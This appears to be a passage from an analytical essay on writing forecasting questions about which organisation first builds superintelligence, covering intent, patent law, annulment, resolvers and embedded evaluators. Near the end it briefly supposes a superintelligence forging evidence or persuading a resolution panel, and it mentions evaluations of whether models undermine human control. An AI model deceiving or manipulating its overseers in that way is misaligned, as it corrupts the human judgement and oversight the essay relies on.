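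Philosophers have disagreed about whether people ever bring about side effects intentionally. Alfred Mele thought they never do, and Michael Bratman thought they sometimes do. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, put the question to 78 people in a Manhattan park, each of whom read one of two stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other story is the same except that the programme helps the environment.

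The chairman is equally indifferent in both stories, but 82% of the people who read about the harm said he caused it intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the help said he helped intentionally. Knobe then asked 42 people about a lieutenant who sends a squad to take a hill and doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. When the move put soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said he did this intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, 30% said so.

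People also gave the chairman and the lieutenant an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the effect was harmful, but only 1.4 for praise when it was helpful. Those who gave more praise or blame were more likely to call the effect intentional. Mele withdrew his view in response to an early version of the paper.

These were small groups of people who happened to be in the park, but the result has held up. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) reports giving the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. The gap was wider than in New York, with 90.5% calling the harm intentional and 7.5% the help. The size of the gap varied with gender, migration background and whether the person held a managerial position, but not with personality.

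Researchers still disagree about the cause. Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman suspected that people say "intentionally" partly to express blame, though Knobe replied that they didn't dispute his findings about how people use the word. The pattern matters more to a forecasting site than its cause. Suppose the criteria require that a company "intentionally developed" the superintelligence, and Birch foresaw the result but didn't care about it. Observers may think Birch's managers got lucky while improving a product if the system cures diseases, but think they knew what they were doing if it causes a disaster.

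A panel vote would make this worse. If five resolvers judged independently and each was as likely to call the result intentional as the German respondents were, a majority would do so about 99% of the time after a harmful outcome and 0.4% of the time after a helpful one. The answer could also depend on when they voted, because a superintelligence might seem beneficial in its first month and catastrophic in its third year.

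The experiments don't directly cover the original Birch case, because the chairman knew what would happen, whereas Birch's staff didn't expect a superintelligence. The experiments also tested the word "intentionally", and people may be less influenced by the outcome when asked only who produced something. Both points are reasons to keep intent out of the criteria, or at least to define it in terms of documents and dates.

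### Inventions that nobody noticed

US patent law has had to deal with cases where someone makes a thing without realising it. For older applications, the patent goes to whoever invented first. Contests over who was first depend largely on the date of "conception", when the inventor forms a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Knobbe Martens' *One Battle After Another*, a law firm article, explains that these contests are becoming rare because a system introduced in 2013 uses the filing date instead.

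Gajarsa (2005) wrote the opinion in *Invitrogen Corporation v. Clontech Laboratories, Inc*, a case much like Birch's, for the Federal Circuit, the US court that hears patent appeals. In 1984, Stephen Goff and Naoko Tanese at Columbia University made about 100 random mutants of a viral gene. The gene's normal enzyme copies RNA into DNA but also destroys the RNA, so scientists can't copy it again. Two of the mutant enzymes still copied RNA but no longer destroyed it, which made them useful for cloning DNA. Goff and Tanese couldn't tell that these two had stopped destroying RNA, because the bacteria they used to produce the enzymes also made their own RNA-destroying enzyme.

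The company Invitrogen had its own mutant working on 27 January 1987. Goff and Tanese identified theirs that March, using a new test. A lower court nevertheless dated Goff's conception to December 1984, when their mutants first existed, or January 1986 at the latest.

The Federal Circuit rejected both dates. Gajarsa wrote that conception requires more than "unrecognized accidental creation", and that an inventor must appreciate what they have made. Goff's research was general, and he testified that "it wasn't that we wanted one". But by late 1986 he had begun to suspect that the mutants had the valuable property, and a jury might have found enough evidence for an earlier date than Invitrogen's. The court therefore sent the case back without deciding who was first.

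Gajarsa discusses two older cases that are even stricter. An inventor named Heard made a new catalyst in 1949 and 1950 but didn't know that it contained a new form of alumina. His claim failed against a rival who filed in 1952. Two years before the date he needed to beat, another inventor, Langer, took x-ray photographs that showed a new catalyst. His claim also failed, because there was no evidence that anyone had interpreted the photographs in time. Birch would be in Langer's position if its servers held test results showing superhuman performance and nobody had read them.

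A different part of patent law lets unrecognised results count. A patent is invalid if an earlier publication "anticipates" it by disclosing the same invention. The Federal Circuit's *Schering Corporation v. Geneva Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2003) concerned loratadine, the allergy drug sold as Claritin. Schering patented loratadine in 1981, and later patented DCL, a compound that forms in the body when a patient takes the drug and that the first patent didn't mention. When the first patent expired, other companies wanted to sell loratadine, but patients who took it would inevitably have made DCL and so infringed the second patent.

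The court held that the first patent anticipated the second, and that this did not require anyone to have recognised DCL at the time. Otherwise Schering could have stopped the public from using an old drug in the old way. Judge Newman dissented when the court declined to rehear the case, *Schering Corporation v. Geneva Pharmaceuticals*, objecting that DCL was a new compound that Schering's inventor had discovered, isolated and described.

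The rule has limits. The court stressed that DCL forms every time under normal conditions, in easily detectable amounts. It contrasted this with an earlier case about americium, a radioactive element, in which a later inventor could still claim an isotope that an older nuclear process might have produced. That process could have made at most a billionth of a gram of the isotope in 40 tons of material, too little for anyone to detect.

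Suppose Birch publishes its agents and their instructions in April, and anyone who runs them will reliably get a superintelligence. Birch's own copies build one in May, but nobody notices until August. Cedar, which in this version has no earlier system, deliberately builds one in June and recognises it the same day. Under the conception cases, Cedar comes first, because Birch didn't appreciate what it had until August. Under *Schering*, Cedar's superintelligence isn't new, because Birch had already published a method that inevitably produces one.

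The comparison is imperfect because anticipation only prevents the later claimant from getting a patent and doesn't make the earlier one the inventor, whereas a market has to resolve to somebody. *Schering* also relied on a published patent, so it wouldn't help Birch if the agents were secret. Nor would it help if the third successor was a fluke that most runs would never repeat. But the two approaches have different purposes, since the conception cases reward people for understanding what they have made, while *Schering* protects everyone else's right to keep using what was already available. A question writer has to decide whether the market is about which company first understood superintelligence or which company's work first produced it.

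### Three rules for credit

A question writer could credit whichever company the origin rule identifies, regardless of intent. The writer could instead require the company to have aimed at superintelligence, or credit it only from the day it recognised that it had one. The table shows who would win under each rule if Cedar deliberately built and recognised a superintelligence in June.

| Rival to Cedar | Ignore intent | Require aim | Require recognition |
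|---|---|---|---|
| Birch's third successor qualifies in May, and Birch notices in August | Birch | Cedar | Cedar |
| Alder releases a qualifying model in January and notices in September | Alder | Cedar, unless Alder's general mission counts | Cedar |
| The same, but a user notices in March | Alder | Cedar, unless Alder's general mission counts | Alder or Cedar, depending on whose recognition counts |
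| Safe Superintelligence Inc. has a qualifying system in May and confirms it in August | Safe Superintelligence | Safe Superintelligence | Cedar |

Researchers had improved a model's results after its release before the 2025 Olympiad. In 2022, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google found that adding "Let's think step by step" before an OpenAI model's answer made it far better at arithmetic, raising its score on one set of problems from about 18% to 79%. OpenAI had trained the model, but outsiders were the first to publish this way of improving its results so much.

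If something similar happened with a superintelligence, a criterion that required the developer to have aimed for it would have to specify which aim counts. Alder may have trained the model as a coding assistant while its website promised to build superintelligence one day. If a company's general mission is enough, any company that states such a mission would get credit even for a superintelligence it built by accident. If the purpose of the training run matters, the resolver would need to see internal plans.

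Requiring recognition gives odd results when a user notices first. Spotting an ability in someone else's product doesn't make the user its developer. The conception cases don't support treating the user as one, because the rivals who recognised an invention in those cases had also made one themselves. If the user wrote a scaffold that supplied the missing ability, the tests of causal contribution would apply. Even a user who isn't the developer might affect who wins. Alder beats Cedar if anyone's recognition counts, because the user discovered the ability in March. If only the developer's recognition counts, Alder loses because nobody told it until September, even though its model was public the whole time.

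The criteria would also need to define recognition. They should probably require more than an engineer's hunch in a chat message but less than a vote by the board. Goff's suspicion in late 1986, based on "hints" from failed tests, falls between the two, and the Federal Circuit thought a jury should decide whether it was enough.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is the clearest case of a developer that has declared superintelligence as its aim. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever co-founded it in 2024, and an NVIDIA press release (2026) says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". SSI had raised more than $7 billion by July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a launch might be near, but none followed. As of 26 November, 29 months after its founding, SSI had released no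 model, product, paper or public demonstration, according to the forecaster FutureSearch (2026), which gave a 40% chance that this would still be true at the end of 2028. In a separate forecast that month, FutureSearch (2026) gave a 5% chance of any release or demonstration before 2027.

Aiming to build a superintelligence proves little. SSI has had that aim since its founding, but it still needs a system that crosses the threshold, and outsiders can't tell how close it is. Requiring the aim could also produce a wrong answer. If Birch built a superintelligence by accident in 2027 and SSI built one on purpose in 2030, a market on the first superintelligence would resolve to SSI, even though Birch's came first. That market would be about the first deliberate superintelligence, and its title should make this clear.

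If SSI's system turned out to be dangerous, someone could argue that SSI had not built what it aimed to build, which was a "safe" superintelligence. Anscombe's approach handles this easily, because SSI would have built a superintelligence intentionally and an unsafe one unintentionally. Criteria that required a company to have built "what it set out to build" would handle this case less well.

A rule that ignores intent is also the hardest to game. Any company can easily say it aims to build superintelligence, and if a company must recognize that it has superintelligence to count as the first developer, companies have a reason to claim it as early as possible. Ignoring intent therefore seems the best default for a question about who developed the first superintelligence. This rule doesn't show which company could have prepared for a superintelligence or kept it under control, but a separate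 question about recognition could help show that.

### Evidence of what a company expected

If a question does depend on what a company expected, the resolver needs evidence of those expectations, and the dispute over patents on CRISPR gene editing shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. The University of California and its partners claimed to have conceived of a system for editing DNA in animal and plant cells before the Broad Institute had one working. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, which decides such disputes, relied heavily on the California scientists' own doubts. Jennifer Doudna had called one result "very exciting" in August 2012, but by October she was calling further results "disappointing" and wondering whether the design itself was at fault.

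In *Regents of the University of California v. Broad Institute, Inc* (2025), the Federal Circuit held that inventors don't need to know that their invention will work, although a "bare hope" of success is not enough. It found that the board had made a legal error by not considering whether the scientists' doubts led them to change their idea in substance. Sherkow's *A "Bare Hope of A Result"* (2025) criticises the decision as self-contradictory and in tension with the law on conception.

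In March 2026, the board ruled for the Broad Institute again. Noonan (2026) complains in *The Decision on Priority* that the board again dwelt on the California scientists' frustrations while seeming to ignore similar ones at the Broad. One researcher there had written that it was "really a pity" the lab hadn't worked out the system before seeing California's paper.

A resolver with access to Birch's emails would have the same difficulty. An engineer who wrote "this will never work" may still have been trying to build a superintelligence, and one who wrote "this could be it!" may write that about every project. Actions are probably better evidence. If Birch rented ten times the computing power its product needed, or tested the agents for dangerous abilities before letting them run, that suggests somebody expected more than a better product.

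The resolver probably wouldn't have the emails, though. Patent disputes produce laboratory notebooks and sworn testimony, but a forecasting site can't force a company to hand over anything. It would have to rely mostly on public statements, which companies write with investors and regulators in mind. Statements made after the event are even less reliable, because a company has a reason to insist that it planned everything if it wants the credit, or that nobody could have known if it faces lawsuits. For much the same reason, Gajarsa required objective evidence to back up an inventor's testimony in the Invitrogen case. A question writer could accept only documents that the company had published, or given to a third party, before the system crossed the threshold.

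One Manifold market, on whether the company that produces the first AGI will prioritise corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down), already depends on what a company says about its own aims. Under the draft rules, the first AGI is whichever one resolves the Metaculus question on the first general AI system. The market resolves Yes if the organisation responsible for creating that AGI describes its safety approach as putting corrigibility above any other goal its AIs might have. If no such AGI exists by 2050, the market resolves N/A. The market's creator also planned to judge whether the AGI was made in the spirit of a set of essays on corrigibility by Max Harms.

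An accidental AGI could pass one of these tests and fail the other. Birch might sincerely describe corrigibility as its top priority and train its own agents accordingly, but the agents might not pass that priority on to their successors. Birch's description would then support a Yes even though the way the third successor was made would support a No. If Birch had never expected to build an AGI, it might not have a safety approach for one.

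The creator published the draft and asked readers which ambiguities to clarify. One possible change was to replace the Metaculus date with something closer to the start of recursive self-improvement. The creator was wary of this because they expected AI to take over most of the work gradually, with no clear threshold, and doubted that laboratories would reveal how much of their progress came from AI improving AI. Another idea was to wait until an AI company replaced its chief executive with an AI. The creator liked that as a sign but expected the law to require a human nominally in charge, which could hide the change for years.

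## What unclear wording does to a forecast, and who settles the answer

If a question doesn't specify whether a company must have aimed at superintelligence, forecasters have to predict both what will happen and how the resolver will read the rules. They can give only one number, so the published probability combines their doubts about the wording with their doubts about AI, and readers can't separate the two.

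### One number for several readings

Suppose a market asks whether Birch will develop the first superintelligence, and its rules say nothing more. A trader gives a 60% chance that a system descended from Birch's agents will come first, a 20% chance that Birch will get there first on purpose, and a 10% chance that people at Birch will design the winning system themselves. The resolver might require any of the three. The trader's best forecast is

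$$p = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

where w is the chance that the resolver adopts a given reading and p with a subscript is the probability of Yes under it. If the trader gives the three readings weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the forecast is 0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 10%, or 38%.

Nobody who had settled on one reading would forecast 38%. That figure is 22 percentage points too low for someone who wants to know whether Birch's agents will lead to a superintelligence, and 18 points too high for someone who wants to know whether Birch will build one deliberately.

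The price can also move when nothing has changed in AI. If a comment from the market's creator raises the weight of the first reading to 0.8, and the other two shrink in proportion, the forecast rises from 38% to 51%. On a price chart, this rise would look like one caused by a breakthrough at Birch.

The weights may also depend on what happens. Knobe's results suggest that a panel might attribute intent to Birch after a disaster but not after a success. Each probability in the formula therefore has to be the chance of Yes given that the resolver adopts the corresponding reading.

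### How annulment changes the forecast

Annulment distorts forecasts in another way. Annulled questions don't affect anyone's score, so a forecaster does best by reporting the chance of Yes among the cases that resolve. That is a problem if Yes is harder to establish than No, as it probably is for superintelligence. A company could keep its system secret, or experts could disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

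Suppose the true chance that a superintelligence will exist by 2035 is 40%, and that half of the Yes cases and 90% of the No cases resolve cleanly.

| Outcome | True chance | Resolves cleanly | Ends in annulment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| No | 60% | 54% | 6% |
| Total | 100% | 74% | 26% |

The best forecast is 0.20/0.74, or 27%. In general, if p is the true chance of Yes, and a and b are the shares of Yes and No cases that resolve cleanly, the forecast is

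$$q = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

If a and b are equal, the forecast is accurate however many questions are annulled. If they differ, a reader who knew both could correct the forecast by multiplying the published odds by b/a. Here the published odds are 20 to 54, and multiplying by 0.9/0.5 gives 2 to 3, which is the original 40%. But nobody can know these rates in advance for an event that has never happened.

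### Zelenskyy's suit

In 2025, Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. The market would resolve Yes if, according to a consensus of credible reporting, photographs or video showed him wearing one. On 24 June he arrived at a NATO summit dinner in The Hague in a black jacket, matching trousers and a collared shirt, without a tie.

Several news outlets called the outfit a suit. The menswear writer Derek Guy thought that it met the technical definition but that most people wouldn't think of it as one. Traders disputed a proposal to resolve the market Yes, and Polymarket posted a note saying that no consensus of credible reporting had confirmed that it was a suit. The dispute went to holders of the UMA token, and the market resolved No in July, after more than $200 million in trading.

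Everyone could see what Zelenskyy was wearing. Yes was certain under the technical definition and impossible under the everyday one, so the price of a Yes share after the dinner was the chance that the voters would choose the technical definition. The named source didn't help much, because journalists who write "suit" in a caption aren't ruling on what counts as one. "AGI" is much harder to define than "suit", and Polymarket's market on whether OpenAI will announce AGI also accepts a consensus of credible reporting.

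Some losing traders alleged that large token holders had voted to protect their own bets, though the question's wording could support either answer. The system allows such voting, because anyone can buy UMA tokens and voters may also hold shares in the market. UMA rewards voters who side with the majority and penalises those who don't. This discourages careless voting, but it also gives voters a reason to vote as they expect others to, even if they think the evidence supports a different answer.

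A smaller market, worth about $7 million, had gone wrong more plainly that March. Traders bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April, and the market resolved Yes although the two countries hadn't signed one. One holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes through three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its own clarification but refused to refund the losers.

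### Authors, staff and councils

Only a question's author knows what they meant to ask. But authors can lose interest or close their accounts, as the creator of the market on OpenAI hinting at AGI did. On Manifold, they can also trade in the markets they resolve. Platform staff are more likely to be around in 2060 and can resolve similar questions consistently, but they have little time for each question and can't demand documents from Cedar.

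Expert panels can spend longer on a question. In 2023, forecasters who compiled a list of AI questions for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, suggested a "resolution council" that would make a subjective judgement when no other source could supply an answer. Many of the questions, such as how much computing power the largest training run had used or what share of work hours people spent overseeing AI, would resolve to the council's best estimate. The council would also estimate the Chinese government's spending on training AI, which the forecasters didn't expect China to disclose.

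This lets people ask about important things that nobody publishes, but it also means that forecasters are predicting an estimate, which may be wrong. The forecasters also discussed a question about how much risk of an AI takeover would come from the first training run of a given size. They wrote that a council could resolve it but wouldn't necessarily know any more than the people making the forecasts. A council asked whether Cedar had a secret superintelligence in March would be in the same position unless Cedar gave it access.

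### AI systems as resolvers

An AI resolver is cheap enough to use on thousands of questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and resolve them a few weeks after the year ended. Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and answered each question separately. Their answers differed on 131 questions, and an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 acted as tiebreaker on those.

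A human expert then resolved a random sample of 100 of the questions and found four errors. The agents had given one wrong Yes and one wrong No, and had answered two questions that they should have annulled. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that 3.9% of the questions needed annulment, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus.

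The low error rate obscures how rarely the system annuls questions. If 3.9% of all 1,499 questions needed annulment, the total would be about 58, but the system annulled only five, all through Opus. The Gemini agents tended to accept search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source. With a resolver like this, forecasters have reason to allow less for annulment and more for a wrong answer.

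Some of the hardest questions for the agents required proof that something had not happened, when few people would have reported it if it had. Naming the first superintelligence requires the same kind of proof. To pay the people who bet on Birch, a resolver has to conclude that Cedar did not have a superintelligence earlier, and a lack of news stories about a secret system is weak evidence that it didn't exist.

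The test questions were also easy in other ways. They resolved within about three months, and the human expert needed only 13 minutes each on average. None required an AI to decide whether its own maker had beaten a rival. If Gemini had to rule on whether Alphabet or Anthropic built the first superintelligence, traders would have reason to object even if it ruled correctly. Adding models from several companies would help, unless they all relied on the same mistaken news report.

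### OpenAI, Microsoft and the declaration of AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI have already had to decide who settles a question like this when a great deal of money depends on the answer. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, except for AGI. OpenAI's board would determine when the company had reached AGI, so OpenAI could have withheld a system from its largest investor by declaring it to be AGI.

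In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed the year before on a financial definition of AGI. OpenAI would have achieved it when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is easier to check than general intelligence, though someone still has to judge what a system "could" earn. The definition also measures potential profit rather than intelligence, so a chatbot that sold enough advertising might meet it, and a superintelligence that OpenAI used only for research might not earn anything.

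Under a new agreement in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run until 2032 and would now cover systems made after AGI, so Microsoft would lose less from a declaration than before.

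The panel prevents OpenAI from gaining just by declaring AGI. But it acts only after OpenAI does so, so it wouldn't reveal an AGI that the company kept quiet about. In their announcement, the companies also didn't name the panel's members or give the definition they would use. Forecasters in a market that relied on the panel would therefore know who settles the question, but not what threshold the panel would apply.

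The contract has changed again since then. In July 2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported that Microsoft had given up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products. Anyone who wants to use the panel to resolve a question should first check that the current contract still gives it a role, and should name a replacement in case a later contract doesn't.

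OpenAI's own statements are a poor substitute. According to 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, an OpenAI executive said the company was 80% of the way to AGI. Without a published scale, outsiders can't tell what the remaining 20% is or whether OpenAI has completed it.

### What embedded assessors can verify

A resolver who doesn't want to rely on a company's word needs someone inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Evaluators with only that access would never have seen Cedar's system, because Cedar didn't release it.

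In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was starting to receive employee-like access. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team has six researchers with company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of how its models work. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

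METR had been working unpaid at Anthropic since August to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. At 40 hours a week, that is roughly 1,100 hours of work, about 5,000 times as long as Bosse and colleagues' expert spent on a typical question.

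METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A resolver could therefore cite METR's verdict but couldn't check how METR had reached it.

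Access to a company's private figures doesn't settle whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. On a market with a threshold of 2, that calculation would support a No, although nobody could measure the speedup to within 0.03.

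Anthropic and METR also differed over a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could not be more definite despite months of access and a threshold written in advance, so an assessor asked about superintelligence may not reach a firmer conclusion either.

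OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and that OpenAI will decide whether to grant requests for more. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will also have scoped access but may explain publicly what limited their work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

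| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Subject | How fast AI research is speeding up | Whether models try to undermine human control | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| Main limit on publication | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence | Nothing based on staff conversations without OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

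None of these assessors has the job of looking for a superintelligence. If one came across Cedar's secret system, the terms of its agreement would determine whether anyone involved in a market ever found out. Transluce's terms would let it test the system but not publish the results, though the full report would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo could report what an engineer had said about the system only if the company formally confirmed it or Apollo could prove it independently. If the company refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal.

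Some critics doubt that such assessors are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's social ties to the industry would disqualify an accountant from an audit. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These problems matter less for a forecasting question than for safety, since a resolver needs accurate facts but doesn't need the power to stop anyone. Still, a friend of Cedar's engineers would be a poor choice to certify that Cedar came first. Even an assessor with full access to Anthropic and OpenAI wouldn't know from that access what a third company had.

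### Resolution after a superintelligence exists

Traders in ordinary markets assume that the world will be much the same after the event. A superintelligence could kill everyone, make money nearly worthless, or leave one company or government in control of the courts and the banks. Traders have little reason to bet on outcomes in which they couldn't collect the payout or wouldn't care about it.

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a superintelligence by 2035, and a payout would be useful to the winners in only half of those cases. A trader who buys a Yes share at price q gains 1 − q in the 15% of cases where the payout is useful, and loses q in the 70% where the answer is No. The trader ignores the 15% where the payout is useless. The bet breaks even at a price of 0.15/0.85, or about 18%. This is the annulment formula again, with a equal to 0.5 and b equal to 1. Metaculus points have the same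 problem as money, since rankings would not matter to forecasters after a catastrophe.

Prices on which developer will be first can also become misleading. Suppose Birch and Cedar each have a 50% chance of building the first superintelligence, but Birch is careless. Payouts remain useful in 40% of the cases where Birch wins and 80% of those where Cedar does. Birch's fair price is then 0.20/0.60, or 33%. A reader would conclude that Cedar was twice as likely to win, when traders thought the two were equally likely to win and Birch was more dangerous.

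Some traders may push prices the other way. A programmer who expects a superintelligence to take their job but not kill them might buy Yes shares as insurance and pay more than they think the odds justify. The size of either effect is hard to know, and prices in a small market could reflect the worries of two or three people.

The resolver might not stay independent. A superintelligence that wanted to claim or avoid the credit could write convincing false evidence or persuade a panel. Its owner could buy enough tokens to decide a vote. An AI resolver might by then be a version of that same superintelligence. A government might also classify everything about the system, leaving the site working normally but without evidence to resolve the question.

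### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy for a question with several readings is to ask a separate question for each. Birch's backers would then see 60%, 20% and 10% instead of 38%. But the same traders would have to divide their attention among three markets, and several of Manifold's markets on these subjects already have fewer than twenty traders. Authors can also publish rulings on invented cases before a question opens, which moves most of the weight to one reading without splitting the market. They won't think of every case, though, and if they make a ruling after trading has started, traders who had read the rules differently lose money.

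A site could reduce the effect of annulment by paying out on a probability when the facts remain unclear, as Christiano planned to do for the Olympiad. In the earlier example, 20% of cases are unclear but truly Yes, and 6% are unclear but truly No. A resolver who knew these proportions would pay 0.20/0.26, or 77 cents, for each Yes share in an unclear case. The fair price would then be 0.20 + 0.26 × 0.77, which is the correct 40%. If the resolver instead paid 50 cents in every unclear case, the price would be 33%, which is closer to 40% than the 27% under annulment. But a resolver who can choose any number from 0 to 100 is a more attractive target for lobbying.

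If companies keep their strongest systems secret, whoever settles the question will need access agreed in advance. A company could promise to let a standing panel inspect its strongest systems every few months and publish a dated yes or no on whether any of them is superintelligent, even if the evidence stayed confidential. The terms that METR and Transluce accepted suggest that companies will agree to inspections more readily than to publication. A company that refused inspection could still build the first superintelligence, and the panel would then wrongly credit another company.

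One solution for bets that might never pay out is for one side to pay at the start. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. Paying Yudkowsky first meant that whoever won could spend the money. But the lender has to trust the borrower to repay. A prediction market normally holds both sides' stakes until the question is settled, and it can't pay one out early without risking a default.

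Sites can also score forecasts before the event. They could compare today's forecast with the average forecast a year later, or ask people to predict what a panel of experts will say, as the LEAP survey did. Forecasters would then get their reward while it still mattered to them. But they would be predicting other people's opinions, and if they expected the panel to underrate the chance of a superintelligence, they would score best by underrating it too.

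## A sample question and how it handles hard cases

An author can build many of these remedies into a question before it opens. The question below is an invented example. Its possible answers are named organisations, "another organisation" and "none".

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Title | Which organisation will have developed the earliest verified superintelligence? |
| Threshold | The system beats the best human result on at least 950 of 1,000 secret tasks. The tasks cover 100 fields of non-physical work, and people can check every result. Before the question opens, five leading specialists attempt each task with the tools of that year. |
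| System | The system consists of the weights, the software around them and all the copies that one operator runs together on a task. Computing may cost no more than $10,000 a task at list prices on the day of the test. |
| Dates | A system's date is the first day on which dated records show that the tested version existed. The panel accepts evidence for one year after it first verifies a system, then picks the system with the earliest date. |
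| Origin | The developer is the organisation whose staff last approved a training run for the system or for an earlier system in its lineage. Training by someone who stole the weights doesn't count. Later mergers don't change the answer. |
| Intent | Nobody needs to have intended, expected or recognised the result. |
| Resolver | A panel of three decides by majority and publishes its reasons. The author names the members and three substitutes before the question opens. None of them may trade on the question or have financial ties to an AI company. |
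| Annulment | If the panel has verified no system by the end of 2050, the answer is "none". The panel annuls the question only if it can't get the records it needs to identify the developer, or if fewer than three members and substitutes remain. |

### What each clause gives up

The title includes the word "verified" because Metaculus tells its moderators to check that a headline covers exactly what the criteria cover. As a result, the question doesn't address who was really first, which is what most people would rather ask.

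Using human results from before the opening date keeps the threshold fixed while people get better AI tools. The threshold leaves out work whose results nobody can check, such as moral judgement. It is also expensive, since the specialists would need 5,000 working days if each attempt took a day. Even with 1,000 tasks, a system that would win at only 94% of all such tasks would pass by luck about one time in ten.

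The system clause counts everything the operator runs, because that determines what the system can do in practice. The cost limit stops a developer from passing just by renting more computers. However, the clause does not distinguish a good model from a good scaffold.

The date clause stays close to the ordinary meaning of "first". Metaculus likewise asks forecasters to predict when an event meets the criteria, even if conclusive evidence appears only later. The one-year deadline makes payouts final, but a company that hides its system for longer can't win.

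The origin rule is fairly easy to apply because approval of a training run leaves a record, but it gives Alder no credit for its base model. Manifold's market on who will first reveal human-level AGI has a different rule for mergers and joint projects. The partner that leads the core research wins, even if another partner pays for it. If nobody clearly leads, the partner higher on the list of answers wins, so Google would beat Stanford University in an evenly shared project only because the market's author typed its name first. The sample question names the company as it was on the day of approval, so the answer doesn't show who controls the system now.

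The panel ignores intent, so it doesn't have to work out what anyone was thinking. The drawback is that the answer doesn't show whether the developer could have prepared for a superintelligence.

The question needs a panel because checking the evidence would take far longer than a site's staff can usually spend. On Metaculus, the panel would have to be a Resolution Council. A member who is 50 now would be 74 by the end of 2050, and Metaculus could replace any member who became unavailable, so forecasters can't be certain who will judge.

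"None" is one of the answers because Metaculus warns against questions that can realistically only resolve Yes or be annulled. If nobody has human-level AGI by 2030, Manifold's market instead resolves to whoever has made the most progress. Another Manifold market is about which AI company's system will be responsible for the deaths of at least 5,000 Americans by the end of 2027. It resolves N/A if there is no such disaster, so its prices show each company's chance of being responsible if one happens. The drawback of "none" is that it would also be the answer if a superintelligence existed but nobody had let the panel test it.

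### Six versions of the case

| Version | Answer | Where the wording still fails |
|---|---|---|
| As first told | Birch | Cedar may have been first, but the panel can't know |
| Cedar's earlier system comes to light two years after the panel verifies Birch's | Birch | Everyone now knows that the answer is wrong |
| A thief copies Birch's trained model and runs the agents, which build the successors | Birch, if the panel can test the system | The thief has little reason to submit it, so a later system could win |
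| Birch's agents pass only as a collective | Birch, if a task costs $10,000 or less | The cost limit and the date clause can conflict |
| Alder foresaw the result and Birch did not | Birch | Alder gets no credit, even if it published its weights hoping for this |
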